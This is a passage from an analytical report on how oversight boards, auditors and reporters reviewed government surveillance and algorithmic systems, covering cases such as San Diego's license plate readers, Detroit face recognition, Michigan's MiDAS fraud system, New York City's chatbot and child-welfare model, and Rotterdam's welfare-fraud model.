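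The members could not say whether the system itself was good, because they didn't know what it was. The chair of Oakland's commission argued in Voice of San Diego that the members had "no realistic shot" at judging it on the merits. City officials had put two controversial items on the agenda of the board's first meeting, before it had bylaws or training. Still, the memo correctly identified the proposal as incomplete. The council approved the cameras in August anyway. In November the board warned that the contract did not prohibit the vendors from sharing data.

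### Who found the plate-reader problems

The city's agreement said that other agencies would not have access to the police department's license plate database, which Flock Safety ran as a subcontractor. But when the first plate readers went live in late December 2023, a setting was wrong, and other California police agencies could search the data for nearly three weeks.

Lieutenant Kris McAndrew told the board about this in a June 2025 memo, *Update on Automatic License Plate Reader (ALPR) Use Policy and Audit Improvements*. An internal police audit had found the mistake in January 2024, and Flock had corrected it at once. But the police left it out of their February 2025 annual report to the board, and noticed this only while answering a public-records request. San Diego Voice & Viewpoint credited the board with spotting the omission. McAndrew's version is more likely, because the memo was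 addressed to the board's chair, who would have known if the board had found the omission.

The memo also contains an arithmetic mistake. It reports 12,914 outside searches, but the daily figures add up to 13,609, and subtracting the 795 from a day when no cameras were on leaves 12,814. The Times of San Diego (2025) repeated the wrong total. The extra hundred searches make no practical difference, particularly as each search covered Flock's whole network and San Diego had at most 41 cameras running. But the memo was meant to correct an earlier report, and a privacy analyst could have checked the total in an hour.

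The police had been more open about sharing data with federal agencies. In their 2024 annual report, they recorded ten cases of sharing data with Homeland Security Investigations or Customs and Border Protection. KPBS's *Why are CA police illegally sharing license plate data with federal agencies?* (2025) reported that they had shared data with federal agencies about 60 times that year. The police said none of the cases concerned immigration, but the state's attorney general had advised in October 2023 that California law bars police from giving plate data to any federal or out-of-state agency, whatever the purpose.

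Seth Hall, a privacy advocate, read the annual report and pointed out the conflict with state law to NBC San Diego by March 2025. The board raised the conflict in April in a memo on the *San Diego Police Department’s 2025 Annual Surveillance Report* (2025), and asked the council to suspend the plate readers until the police changed their policy. The police banned all such sharing in May. McAndrew wrote that the police had reviewed the policy at the board's recommendation, while KPBS reported that the sharing stopped after the attorney general got involved.

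By the definitions used here, the board's memo confirmed a problem that an advocate had already publicized. But the advocate found it in a report that the ordinance required the police to write. The police had not treated the sharing as a problem and reported no violations of their policy.

In the clearest catch, San Diego's fire department was answering the standard questions for its annual report when it noticed that it had given Immigration and Customs Enforcement access to the lifeguards' cameras at Mission Beach and Ocean Beach. The department worked with the board to change its policy and end the access, board member Tim Blood told KPBS for *Advocates urge San Diego leaders to end license plate surveillance system* (2025). The problem came to light without an investigation because staff had to answer a question they might otherwise never have asked themselves.

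Elsewhere in California, state officials and plaintiffs raised many of the problems. In 2020 the state auditor examined four law enforcement agencies and found police keeping license plate data too long and sharing it with agencies that had no right to it, inewsource (2022) reported. The Marin County sheriff's office was one of the four, and activists later sued the sheriff for sharing data with federal immigration agencies. In November 2026, six years after the audit, the county's new civilian oversight commission called for a halt to the license plate readers, according to *Flock cameras under scrutiny* (Mace, 2026). The state attorney general sued El Cajon, a city near San Diego, in October 2025 for sharing data with federal authorities and police in more than two dozen other states.

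San Francisco tightened its Flock camera rules in October 2026 after similar existing laws had failed to prevent questionable searches, according to Sturm's *SF Tightens Flock Camera Rules; Advocate Says It's ‘Performative’* (2026).

### Ten searches a quarter

In its April 2025 memo, the San Diego board also criticized how the police checked their own searches. It wanted inspectors independent of the staff they inspected, and samples large enough to support conclusions about all the searches. Eight days later, the police ordered each unit that manages a surveillance technology to check at least ten uses every quarter. A separate research unit would inspect another selection of uses once a year.

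Officers ran about 140,000 plate searches in the 2024 fiscal year, or 35,000 a quarter. If 1% were improper, there would be 350 improper searches a quarter, but a random sample of ten searches would include at least one of them only about 10% of the time.

The board's argument about whether the readers were useful was weaker. It divided the 294 investigations in which the police said the readers had helped by the 140,000 searches, and concluded that only 0.2% of searches had produced useful information. But officers may search many times in one case. At a hypothetical average of 20 searches per investigation, the readers would have helped in about 4% of 7,000 investigations. The board was right that the police should publish better measures, but it couldn't calculate the success rate from the ones it had.

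In November 2025 the board advised San Diego to stop using its license plate readers unless the police met conditions including regular outside audits, a summary of complaints and a written statement from Flock that it had not shared data, according to OB Rag's *Will San Diego Keep its 500 License Plate Readers Around the City?* (2025). A council committee unanimously set the advice aside a week later. The full council voted 5 to 3 in December to keep the readers, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology* (2025). Gloria said at the time that staff logged and reviewed every search.

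Then, on November 12, 2026, a Voice of San Diego reporter revealed that the police had used Flock to follow one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim while investigating whether the two had a sexual relationship (McWhinney, 2026, *San Diego Police used Flock to surveil officers, domestic violence victim*). Four days later the council voted 7–0 to end the program. Councilman Raul Campillo, who had praised the city's policy as one of the strongest, had withdrawn his support. Other supporters had already been moving away because of fears about immigration enforcement.

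Larger samples might not have exposed this. The searches were part of an official internal investigation, so an inspector who checked only that each search was tied to a case could have passed them. Someone had to decide that following a victim's car was improper.

### Oakland endorses its plate readers

Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission reached a different conclusion about the same company's plate readers. In June 2026, all five members present found that the benefits outweighed the costs and that civil liberties were safe, according to the *Privacy Advisory Commission Agenda* (2026). They also asked the police to report the following year on whether sharing data with the public works department and the city attorney had been useful.

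A local journalist told the Oakland Review of Books for *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026) that Oakland police recorded about 638 million plates in 2025 and let dozens of other agencies, some outside California, search them through an online form. If he is right and the out-of-state agencies received plate data, Oakland seems to have been breaking the same state law as San Diego, and the commission missed it. He took the figures from the report that the ordinance requires, so the commissioners could have asked about them.

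He had also found that the city still had not signed the $2.25 million Flock contract eight months after the council approved it in December 2025. Commissioners and council members had debated its terms, and the police went on using the cameras while it remained unsigned.

### The West Midlands committee and the match that never happened

The police force for the West Midlands, the English region around Birmingham, has its own data scientists, and an ethics committee advises on their projects, so the committee can discuss a model before anyone builds it. In 2020, for example, members heard a proposal to forecast the number of knife crimes in each area over the next four weeks (*EC Minutes and Advice*, 2020). The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, an elected official who oversees the force, publishes the minutes.

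The committee's most useful advice on accuracy concerned a proposed model of serious violence. The data scientists acknowledged that police data might be insufficient for a valid model, and the committee recommended that they study existing research on what leads to violence before trying to build one (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, 2023). This advice cost almost nothing and came at the right time, though the scientists had raised the doubt about the data themselves.

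A question about a national police analytics system also uncovered a weakness. According to the commissioner's *EC Minutes and Advice* (2022), the presenter explained that police grade intelligence when they first receive it and that nobody updates the grade later. The system could therefore keep using an old grade after the police had learned more.

The committee missed a more basic fault in the force's records. In March 2024 it discussed a reprimand from the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator. According to *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice* (2024), members heard that analytics tools might be assessing people on data that was partly about someone else, that the force had no permanent technical fix, and that nobody could be sure how often this had happened. The chair noted that this affected projects the committee had already reviewed. Members had discussed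 models with the people who built them, but that doesn't reveal whether a record mixes up two people.

West Midlands Police's best-known AI error came from Microsoft Copilot, an everyday office tool. A police report that led to a ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans attending a match at Aston Villa mentioned an earlier match between the Israeli club and West Ham that never took place. Senior officers told a parliamentary committee in December 2025 that AI was not to blame, but in January 2026 it emerged that Copilot had invented the match.

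Members of the ethics body had asked about Copilot. A senior officer told them that the force had already written a policy on who could use it and for what, according to minutes quoted by The JC. The officer said frontline officers would not get it because of the cost, and that training everyone would be very expensive. Members might have learned more by asking how staff would check facts that Copilot supplied. A committee that reviews projects is well placed to examine a forecasting model, but staff don't write project proposals for routine tasks such as looking up a football fixture.

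### Detroit counts searches, not wrong arrests

Detroit's Board of Police Commissioners, a civilian body, approved the policy that governs the police department's use of face recognition. The software compares a suspect's picture with a database of photographs and suggests possible matches. The policy limits its use to still images of suspects in violent crimes or home invasions, according to Security Magazine's *Detroit Police Can Continue to Use Facial Recognition*.

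The Detroit Police Department sends the board a report every week. Its *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) for one week in September gives the number of searches, the crimes involved and the number of leads. It lists no searches that violated policy that year. In BridgeDetroit's *What we know so far about Detroit's controversial use of facial recognition*, a professor who read earlier reports said it looked like "pretty judicious use."

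Meanwhile, Detroit police had arrested Robert Williams, Michael Oliver and Porcha Woodruff after bad facial recognition matches. Williams spent 30 hours in jail in January 2020, according to The New York Times' *Facial Recognition Led to Wrongful Arrests. So Detroit Is Making Changes*. Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police held her for 11 hours over a carjacking, Bridge Michigan reported. All three sued.

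The weekly reports could be accurate without revealing these arrests. A search can follow every rule and still produce the wrong person, and the reports don't cover what happens after a search produces a lead. After Woodruff's lawsuit, a vote to stop the police from using the software for a year failed, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *Facial recognition software blasted by DPD board of commissioners*. The police agreed to stricter rules in 2024, when they settled Williams's lawsuit.

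The board could have asked for data on outcomes without creating much work. According to *Detroit Police Department's Use of Facial Recognition Dramatically Down* (Lengel, 2026), the department used the software nine times in 2025, 91% less than in 2023, so there were only about 100 searches in 2023. For each one, a clerk could have recorded whether police arrested the person and whether the case held up. But the department told BridgeDetroit in 2026 that it had no data on how often the software had led to an arrest or conviction.

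### What boards object to

The table lists the main objections from Oakland, San Diego and the West Midlands. The Oakland entry combines two proposals by commissioners. The later one is in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *PAC July 2 Special Meeting Packet* (2020).

| Board | Objection | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland, 2019–20 | The city should not use face recognition or predictive policing | Purpose | The council later banned both |
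| San Diego, 2023 | No named plate-reader vendor, sharing terms or complete list of uses | Sharing, purpose | The council approved the system |
| San Diego, 2023 | No plan for inaccurate plate records | Accuracy | The council approved the system |
| San Diego, 2025 | Police gave plate data to federal agencies | Sharing | Police stopped |
| San Diego, 2025 | Immigration officers could see lifeguard cameras | Sharing | Fire department ended access |
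| San Diego, 2025 | Police should delete plate data after 14 days, not 30 | Retention | Still 30 days in December 2025 |
| West Midlands, 2023 | Police data may be too limited to predict violence | Accuracy | Committee advised more study first |

Only two of the seven concern accuracy, and neither came from a test. The members had only policies and presentations to review. But a volunteer board could arrange some accuracy checks. A plate reader stores a photograph, so San Diego's board could have asked an official to compare 200 photographs with the plate numbers the software had read. If the software misread 10% of plates, the check would find about 20 errors and estimate the error rate to within about 4 percentage points. It would take an afternoon, and the board would not have to rely on a reported range of 10% to 30%.

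### Do boards deter bad proposals?

Defenders of boards can argue that a list of objections leaves out the boards' main benefit, which is that an official who expects to explain a purchase in public may drop a bad idea before anyone outside the department hears of it. The Policing Project bases its case for Oakland's model on this kind of early accountability, in which a department has to justify a technology before buying it.

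Boards probably deter some bad proposals, but this is hard to measure. Gloria complained that few San Diego departments had got a technology through the process, which could mean that the board was deterring bad proposals or that it was overloaded and holding up good ones. A researcher could collect the purchase requests that departments abandoned and ask staff why they dropped them, or compare what Oakland's police bought after 2018 with purchases in a similar city that had no board.

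The boards do not seem to have deterred the police in these cases much. San Diego's police brought their most controversial proposal to a board that was a month old, and did not respond when members offered to help fix it. Oakland's police asked in 2025 for forty to fifty more cameras that could turn and zoom, and a system for connecting residents' own cameras. Both departments could expect their city councils to side with them, as Seattle's did when it approved street cameras against its working group's advice. Deterrence may work better on departments like San Diego's fire department, which had no particular wish to share its cameras with immigration officers and stopped once it noticed it was doing so.

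San Diego's ordinance also made it easier for the council to change its mind. It requires a yearly vote on whether to keep each technology, and the vote on the plate readers was due in December 2026. After the story about the officer and the victim, the council president moved the vote up to November 16, according to PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026). The council could end the program that evening without drafting a new law or waiting for the contract to expire.

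## Which failures did reviews miss, and who found them?

San Diego's privacy board had objected to the city's plate readers for more than three years before a reporter's story led to the program's end within four days. In the seven cases below, reviewers had not publicly objected to the fault before it came out. The cases are Michigan's system for accusing people of unemployment fraud, home care formulas in Arkansas and Idaho, a New York City chatbot, a tool the city uses to score families, live face recognition in New Orleans, and predictions of which Wisconsin students will drop out.

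All seven became public, so nobody can work out a catch rate from them. A list of faults that got past reviewers will show reviewers catching nothing, whether they usually catch 5% of faults or 95%. For the same reason, the list can't show that reporters are better at finding faults than auditors are. But it does help to sort the cases by where the review failed:

1. No review covered the system.
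2. A review covered it, but nobody looked at the part that was faulty.
3. Reviewers looked, but their records could not reveal the fault.
4. Someone saw the fault, and the agency kept using the system.

Faults in the first group are gaps, and those in the second and third are misses. A fault in the fourth group can count as a catch because someone documented it before the public knew, though that didn't help the people affected.

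### Michigan's fraud accusations

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The $47 million program could accuse a claimant of fraud and demand repayment before any employee read the file. FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016) cites a report by the state's technology department that described a system that would work efficiently without human intervention.

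The main cause of the false accusations was wage averaging, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Suppose a worker earns $7,800 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses the job, and truthfully reports no earnings for the other seven weeks. If the software spreads the $7,800 evenly over the quarter, the worker seems to have earned $600 a week while claiming benefits.

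The agency eventually reviewed 62,784 fraud findings against 49,910 people. The results are from *UIA to refund $20.8M* by SBAM, the state's small business association. The last column is calculated from the others.

| How the agency had reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| MiDAS with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |
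| All | 62,784 | 70% | about 44,100 |

FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) gives a higher figure, 93%, for the first 22,427 cases, which the agency had finished reviewing by December 2016.

In Michigan, 44% of the findings that involved staff were wrong too (second row). This matters for other states such as California, where the employment department reports that people review everything its fraud score produces. Cases with and without staff involvement may have differed in other ways, so the table doesn't show how much the staff helped.

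An audit in January 2017 was at least the fifth since 2011 to criticize Michigan's unemployment agency, according to the Associated Press (2017). But one of the earlier audits had faulted the agency for the opposite problem, failing to catch fraud and overpayments. Those mistakes had cost an estimated $260 million, according to Michigan Public's *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* (2011).

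The state auditor general's report on MiDAS came out in February 2016. By then, the agency had already stopped letting the software decide alone, in August 2015, and FOX 17, a local television station, had been reporting on false accusations for months. The auditors confirmed a known problem and helped measure it, finding that fraud findings survived only 8% of appeals, according to OPEN MINDS's *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Appeals can overstate the error rate, as in California, but these were a fair guide, since the agency's own review later reversed 85% of the findings that MiDAS had made alone.

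A second audit, in April 2016, found that in 2014 the agency had not given accused people proper notice, which kept them from appealing in time. That helps explain why the system ran as long as it did despite tens of thousands of wrong accusations. In 2018, the two audits won an award for their impact, according to the Michigan Office of the Auditor General's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) and Claimant Services*.

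State officials could have seen a warning in the budget. Michigan Public (2016) reported that the fund for penalties and interest from people accused of fraud grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. Either fraud had risen enormously or something was wrong with the accusations. Analysts for the state House had noticed the growth by about 2015, when the fund passed $100 million. In 2016 the legislature took $10 million from it to help balance the state budget.

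U.S. Representative Sander Levin of Michigan pressed the state to recheck every fraud finding, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency finished doing so in August 2017. By then, it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Separately, about 3,000 claimants won a $20 million class-action settlement, which a court approved in January 2024 (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). That was more than eight years after the automatic accusations stopped.

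In December 2023, the auditors found another programming fault in MiDAS. According to Michigan Capitol Confidential, the agency had set penalties too low in 49.4% of cases and may have missed the chance to charge $840 million more. The auditors examined these errors, which lost the state money, but no audit of the errors that cost claimants money was published until after the agency had changed its practice.

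### Home care in Arkansas and Idaho

Arkansas and Idaho used formulas to decide how much help disabled people could get at home through Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. In 2016 Arkansas replaced nurses' judgment with an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their answers to a questionnaire and assigned each group a set number of hours. The algorithm cut care for Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32.

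Legal Aid of Arkansas sued, and the coding errors came out because lawyers could question the people responsible under oath. The software didn't account for some people's diabetes and coded cerebral palsy incorrectly. The second error alone gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. In May 2018 a state judge ordered Arkansas to stop using the method, but his reason was that the state had not properly notified the public before adopting it.

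Idaho's formula set yearly budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. Some of them sued in 2012, with help from the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho, and the case grew to cover about 4,000 people. The plaintiffs' lawyers learned that the state had discarded about two-thirds of the records it had meant to build the formula from, because they contained errors or made no sense. In March 2016 a federal judge ruled that the way Idaho set the budgets violated the participants' right to due process.

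Neither state had an AI inventory or required impact assessments when it adopted its formula, so both cases look like gaps. Federal Medicaid officials approve states' home care programs, but that is different from checking how a vendor coded cerebral palsy. If officials in either state tested the formula beforehand and overlooked the faults, that case would be a miss instead.

### A chatbot on the city's own list

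New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners understand the city's rules. In March 2024, reporters from two nonprofit newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, tested it. Its answers wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. It also got the minimum wage wrong. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) describes these tests and what the city did afterward.

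When the story came out, the city had already published its yearly list of algorithmic tools, the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Summary of Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools CY 2023* (2024), which included the chatbot. The entry describes the chatbot as a beta, lists Microsoft and Nuvalence as the vendors, and identifies the OpenAI model that produced the answers. The form has no question about accuracy or testing, so the office could fill it in completely without disclosing whether anyone had checked the answers.

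The same office ran the chatbot and compiled the list, so nobody outside it had to look at the entry before publication. If one answer in five was wrong, an official who asked it 20 questions with known answers would have had about a 99% chance of getting at least one error.

Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot* that the city kept the chatbot online after the story. The city added a warning not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice, improved some answers, and seems to have limited the questions the chatbot would answer. Mayor Eric Adams promised that it would become the best such system in the world.

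Mayor Zohran Mamdani called New York City's chatbot for business owners "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by February 4, almost two years after the first news story about its bad advice. The city's stated reason was to save money, but the idea came from a member of Mamdani's transition team who had read the newsrooms' reporting. It's unclear how many business owners acted on the chatbot's advice.

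### The score that New York families never see

New York City's child welfare agency, the Administration for Children's Services (ACS), has used a model since May 2018 to choose which investigations get an extra review. Seven years later, The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) made public what goes into the model's score. The reporters got the agency's internal technical audit through a public records request.

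The model uses 279 variables, including the family's neighborhood, the mother's age, the number and ages of the siblings, the caretaker's physical and mental health, and the length of calls made to the agency about the child. It does not use race, but according to the internal audit, some variables, such as location, could partly stand in for it. ACS doesn't tell families, their lawyers or its own caseworkers when the model flags a case. Several lawyers and parents first heard of the model from the reporters.

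At least two kinds of review had covered the model. The city had put it on its first list of automated tools and still listed it in 2025. In a 2023 audit, the state comptroller also named it and credited ACS with keeping detailed records of its AI tools and taking steps against bias, City & State reported.

The city's 2023 entry describes the model's input as the agency's own data on a family's involvement with child welfare, such as past investigations and time in foster care. This may be accurate, since ACS probably holds the neighborhood and the mother's age in the same files. But a reader would have had no reason to suspect that either affected the score.

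One disclosure in the same year's list attracted little attention, though a parent's lawyer might have wanted to ask about it. ACS described another model, which recommends low-risk cases for early closure. The agency wrote that caseworkers are not aware that the recommendation comes from machine learning, so that it won't bias them.

The state auditors may well have been right about the records, since ACS had documented its model well enough that journalists could later learn about its weaknesses from the agency's own audit. But the state auditors were examining governance, and the published accounts of their work don't mention the variables, the proxies for race or how often the model was wrong.

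The internal audit found that the model's predictions for the hundreds of cases it flags were "more likely to be incorrect than correct." At about 3,000 reviews a year, that means the model flags more than 1,500 families a year in which the predicted harm would not happen. But severe harm is rare, so even a good model would usually be wrong about the families it flags. On past cases, the model did better than the criteria ACS had used before, such as whether the child was under one year old.

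The internal audit found "substantial variation" across racial and ethnic groups, according to Defector's *New York's use of AI for family policing*, which is highly critical of the agency. ACS attributed the variation partly to real differences between the groups and partly to bias in its data. A spokesperson said ACS uses a mix of current and past data to reduce the problem and checks whether the model performs similarly for each group.

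ACS also argues that the model only selects cases for review and never decides what happens to a family. But reviewers can direct investigators to hold more interviews or consult the agency's lawyers. ACS has not studied whether a review makes it more likely that a child will be removed, and the spokesperson said it wasn't feasible to design an experiment to find out.

Measuring what the review does may not require an experiment. ACS reviews only as many cases as it has staff for, starting with the highest scores, so a family just above the cutoff gets a review while a family with almost the same score just below it doesn't. Comparing what happened to several hundred families on each side would give a reasonable estimate of the review's effect, without denying anyone a review they would otherwise have had.

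### Two ways to use face recognition in New Orleans

In 2022 New Orleans replaced a near-ban on police use of face recognition with an ordinance that strictly limited it. Detectives could use it to investigate violent crimes or find missing people, but only after trying other methods and getting a supervisor's approval. They then had to send the photograph to a state intelligence center, where staff ran the search. According to *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*, published by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the ordinance forbade using the technology as a general tool for tracking people in public. Police also had to report their searches to the city council.

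From 2023, officers got phone alerts from Project NOLA, a private nonprofit camera network run by Bryan Lagarde, a former police officer. About 200 of its cameras compare the faces of passersby with "hot lists" of about 250 people, and on busy days they produce hundreds of matches, according to Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025). The cameras seem to have played a role in dozens of arrests, according to *New Orleans called out for sketchiest use of facial recognition*, a summary of The Washington Post's investigation.

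Two sets of reviewers looked at how the police were using face recognition during this time, and both concluded that they barely used it.

| Reviewer | Period | What the reviewer counted |
|---|---|---|
| City council's consultant | October 2022 to June 2023 | 13 searches, five possible identities (two of them bad matches), no arrests |
| Federal court monitors | 2023 | 19 requests, one useful match |

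The consultant's figures come from Verite News' *NOPD use of facial recognition leads to zero arrests in nine months* (2023), and the monitors' from Government Technology's *New Orleans Considers Expanding Use of Facial Recognition Tech*. The monitors were there because a court agreement called a consent decree had placed the police department under federal oversight.

Both counts could be correct, because they covered requests that officers sent through the official route, and officers could get alerts from Project NOLA without making a request. The live alerts did not appear in the quarterly reports the ordinance required, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans debates real time facial recognition legislation*.

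Both sides of the debate relied on these low numbers. In 2023 a council aide cited the lack of arrests as proof that supporters had been wrong to call the technology essential. Council member Eugene Green, who wanted looser rules, argued in 2025 that police had used it too rarely. Both arguments left out the larger system officers were using at the same time.

Several investigators said in the monitors' report that they were reluctant to make more requests because the results were slow and seldom useful. This could have prompted a reviewer to ask what the investigators were using instead.

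The monitors might have had trouble getting further even if they had asked. In its response to their 2022 report, the NOPD had argued that auditing its face recognition policy was outside the consent decree. The Office of the Consent Decree Monitor's *Monitor's 3rd Quarter of 2023 Report* (2023) shows that the monitors still planned to check compliance with the policy.

Starting with arrests would have been a better approach. Chicago's inspector general found stops linked to the ShotSpotter gunshot detector partly by searching officers' reports for the system's name. A search of New Orleans arrest reports for "Project NOLA" might have turned up live alerts in 2023, if officers mentioned them. It would also have found cases where Project NOLA supplied only ordinary video, so someone would have had to read the results.

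Instead, a police captain and The Washington Post uncovered the fault. The Post began asking for records in February 2025. The captain recognized that the alerts could be a problem, and Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick suspended them on April 7. The Post published its story in May, about two years after the arrangement began.

Whether the police broke the law is disputed. The ordinance let them use face recognition evidence that someone else volunteered, and Lagarde describes his alerts as unsolicited. Rafael Goyeneche, who heads a local anti-crime group, argued in the Metropolitan Crime Commission's *Face Value* that "technically, no law was broken." The ACLU of Louisiana argues that the ordinance did not allow live recognition by a third party.

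The claim that the alerts were unsolicited is weaker if officers were asking for help. According to the ACLU, a resident complained about officers who had sent photographs to Project NOLA, and the department dismissed the complaint because it did not consider the requests a "use" of face recognition. By that reasoning, an officer could ask a private group to run any search and never have to report it. Even if the alerts were legal, the reports gave the council the wrong impression of how much face recognition its police used, which it had been trying to find out.

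*New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech* (French, 2025) reported that state police and federal agencies still received live alerts after the April suspension. Lagarde told NPR in December that he still sent city police unsolicited tips when a camera spotted someone they wanted. The council postponed deciding whether to authorize live face recognition in September, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025), and the proposal had still not advanced by December.

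### Wisconsin's own analysis

Wisconsin's education department did check its Dropout Early Warning System's predictions against what happened. The system predicts whether students in grades six to nine will graduate on time. Twice a year, schools get a list of their students with a color next to each name to show the risk.

In 2021 the department analyzed whether the predictions were fair. The rate of false alarms, in which the system flagged a student who went on to graduate on time, was 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for white students. It was also higher for Hispanic students. Reporters at The Markup published the findings in April 2023. They found that in the nearly two years since the analysis, the department had not told the schools about it and did not appear to have changed the algorithm.

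The reporters also found that when the system predicted a student would not graduate on time, it was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time. As with fraud, low base rates partly explain this, since most students graduate on time.

The department could have defended keeping the system by arguing that more false alarms for Black students meant more help for them, but there was little evidence for this. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who studied about ten years of data, could not establish that the system had raised graduation rates. A false alarm does little harm if it leads a school to offer tutoring, but it can also lead teachers to expect less of a student, and Black students bear more of that harm.

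Either way, the schools needed to know that the warnings were less reliable for Black students. A counselor who knew this could have checked with the student's teachers before acting on a warning. The department could have sent every school a one-page notice without changing the algorithm.

ACS also belongs partly in this group. Its internal audit recorded the model's weaknesses, and the agency kept using the model. But unlike Wisconsin's department, ACS reported taking steps to address them, and it has since retrained the model on newer cases, according to the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation.

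### Who found each fault

| Case | Where review failed | People affected | Who found the fault | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan fraud findings | No review | About 44,100 wrong findings | Affected people, then local reporters | Less than two years |
| Arkansas home care | No review | Hundreds given the wrong hours by one error | Affected people, then a court case | About two years |
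| Idaho home care | No review | About 4,000 in the class action | Affected people, then a court case | Four years from lawsuit to ruling |
| New York City chatbot | Did not look | Unknown | Reporters | About five months |
| New York City child services | Did not look | About 3,000 reviews a year | Reporters, from an internal audit | Seven years |
| New Orleans face recognition | Could not see | About 250 people on hot lists, and everyone the cameras scanned | An insider and reporters | About two years |
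| Wisconsin dropout predictions | Saw it and kept using the system | Students in grades six to nine | Officials, then reporters | Nearly two years after officials knew |

In Michigan, Arkansas and Idaho, the people affected could tell that something was wrong because the state had demanded money from them or cut their care, but they usually couldn't tell why. A falsely accused claimant might have assumed it was a clerical error until reporters or lawyers put many such cases together.

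The chatbot's failures took the least time to find because anyone could test it. A reporter needed only a web browser and some knowledge of the city's laws.

In the other three cases, the people affected had little chance of noticing. A tourist on Bourbon Street doesn't know that a camera has compared her face with a list, and a parent in Brooklyn doesn't know that a model picked her case for another review. These faults came out only because an insider spoke up or an agency had kept records that reporters could obtain. Hidden scores are probably more common among undiscovered faults than among the seven in the table.

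The complaints process at New York City's planned Office of Algorithmic Accountability would help a shopkeeper who got bad advice from a chatbot. It would do much less for a parent whom the Administration for Children's Services has scored without her knowledge, because she wouldn't know to complain. The Digital Fairness Act, a bill in the state legislature, would require agencies to tell people when they have used an automated tool on them and to let them contest the decision.

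## Why are bought systems hard to examine?

Reporters learned what goes into New York City's child welfare score by requesting the agency's audit of its own model under public records law. An agency that buys a score from a company may have nothing similar to release. It often has a contract, a login and a list of results, while the company keeps the model, the data behind it and any tests.

### Five levels of access

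The table lists five levels of access, from least to most. The last column gives a fault that a reviewer with only the access in the row above would probably miss.

| Access | What a reviewer can do | A fault that becomes visible |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Read the contract, the policy for using the tool and the vendor's claims | Nothing limits who can see the data |
| A demonstration | Watch the product work and ask questions | An advertised feature doesn't exist |
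| Logs of past outputs | Compare each flag or score with what happened | Most flags are wrong |
| Test inputs | Submit altered cases and compare the results | Being a woman raises the score by itself |
| The model and its training data | Run any number of cases and check what the model learned from | The model learned about young people from a few dozen examples |

A demonstration can reveal problems that documents don't. In the case of Utah's Banjo contract, one briefing was enough to cast doubt on what the company had written. But the vendor usually chooses the cases, so a fraud tool that is wrong about three flags in four can still get five chosen claims right. Reviewers would need a log of real claims to see the problem.

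The effect of a single trait can be hard to see in logs, because real people differ in many ways at once. Suppose a tool adds ten points to every woman's score, but the women in a city are older than the men and lose ten points for their age. The average scores in the log would be the same for men and women. A reviewer who can submit test inputs could enter the same person twice, once as a man and once as a woman, and see the ten-point difference.

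This kind of test also needs fewer claims and doesn't require investigating any claimants. Without it, detecting that a tool wrongly flags 5% of one group and 7% of another takes about 2,200 honest claims from each, as calculated earlier. With test inputs, an official could submit 500 past claims twice, changing only the claimant's sex. A two-point gap would appear as about ten claims that the tool flagged in one version and not in the other. The test would miss discrimination through other facts, such as a neighborhood, unless the official changed those too.

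Some tools are hard to test with invented cases. California's UI Fraud Detect checks claimants against outside data, so it might flag an invented claimant simply for having no history in that data.

The levels also overlap. A reader would learn about the most deeply hidden fault in the table from a document if the vendor wrote on its fact sheet that it had trained a model on only 52 young people.

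### Rotterdam's model, from outside and inside

That number comes from Rotterdam, where auditors and journalists examined the same welfare-fraud model with very different access. The consulting firm Accenture helped build the model, which the city used from 2017 to 2021. The model turned 315 facts about a person into a score between 0 and 1. The facts included age, gender, neighborhood and caseworkers' comments on the person's appearance. On average, the city investigated the 1,000 highest scorers each year, out of about 30,000 people on welfare. Some had to produce bank statements, and investigators counted the toothbrushes in other people's homes.

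Rotterdam's independent Court of Audit (Rekenkamer Rotterdam) reported on the city's algorithms in April 2021. According to the summary of its report, *gekleurde technologie* ("colored technology"), the city had no complete register of its algorithms and nobody with overall responsibility for them. Nobody could trace the ethical choices behind the fraud model, and residents the city called in could not find out what part the model had played. The auditors also warned that the model could produce biased results, for example by using low literacy as a proxy.

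Journalists at Lighthouse Reports sent more than 100 records requests in a dozen countries (Lighthouse Reports, 2023), and Rotterdam was the only city that agreed to release its model. Getting it took nearly two years. The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts summarizing it instead. The journalists then found the records, without names, in the charts' source code. The city said this should not have happened and asked them to delete the data.

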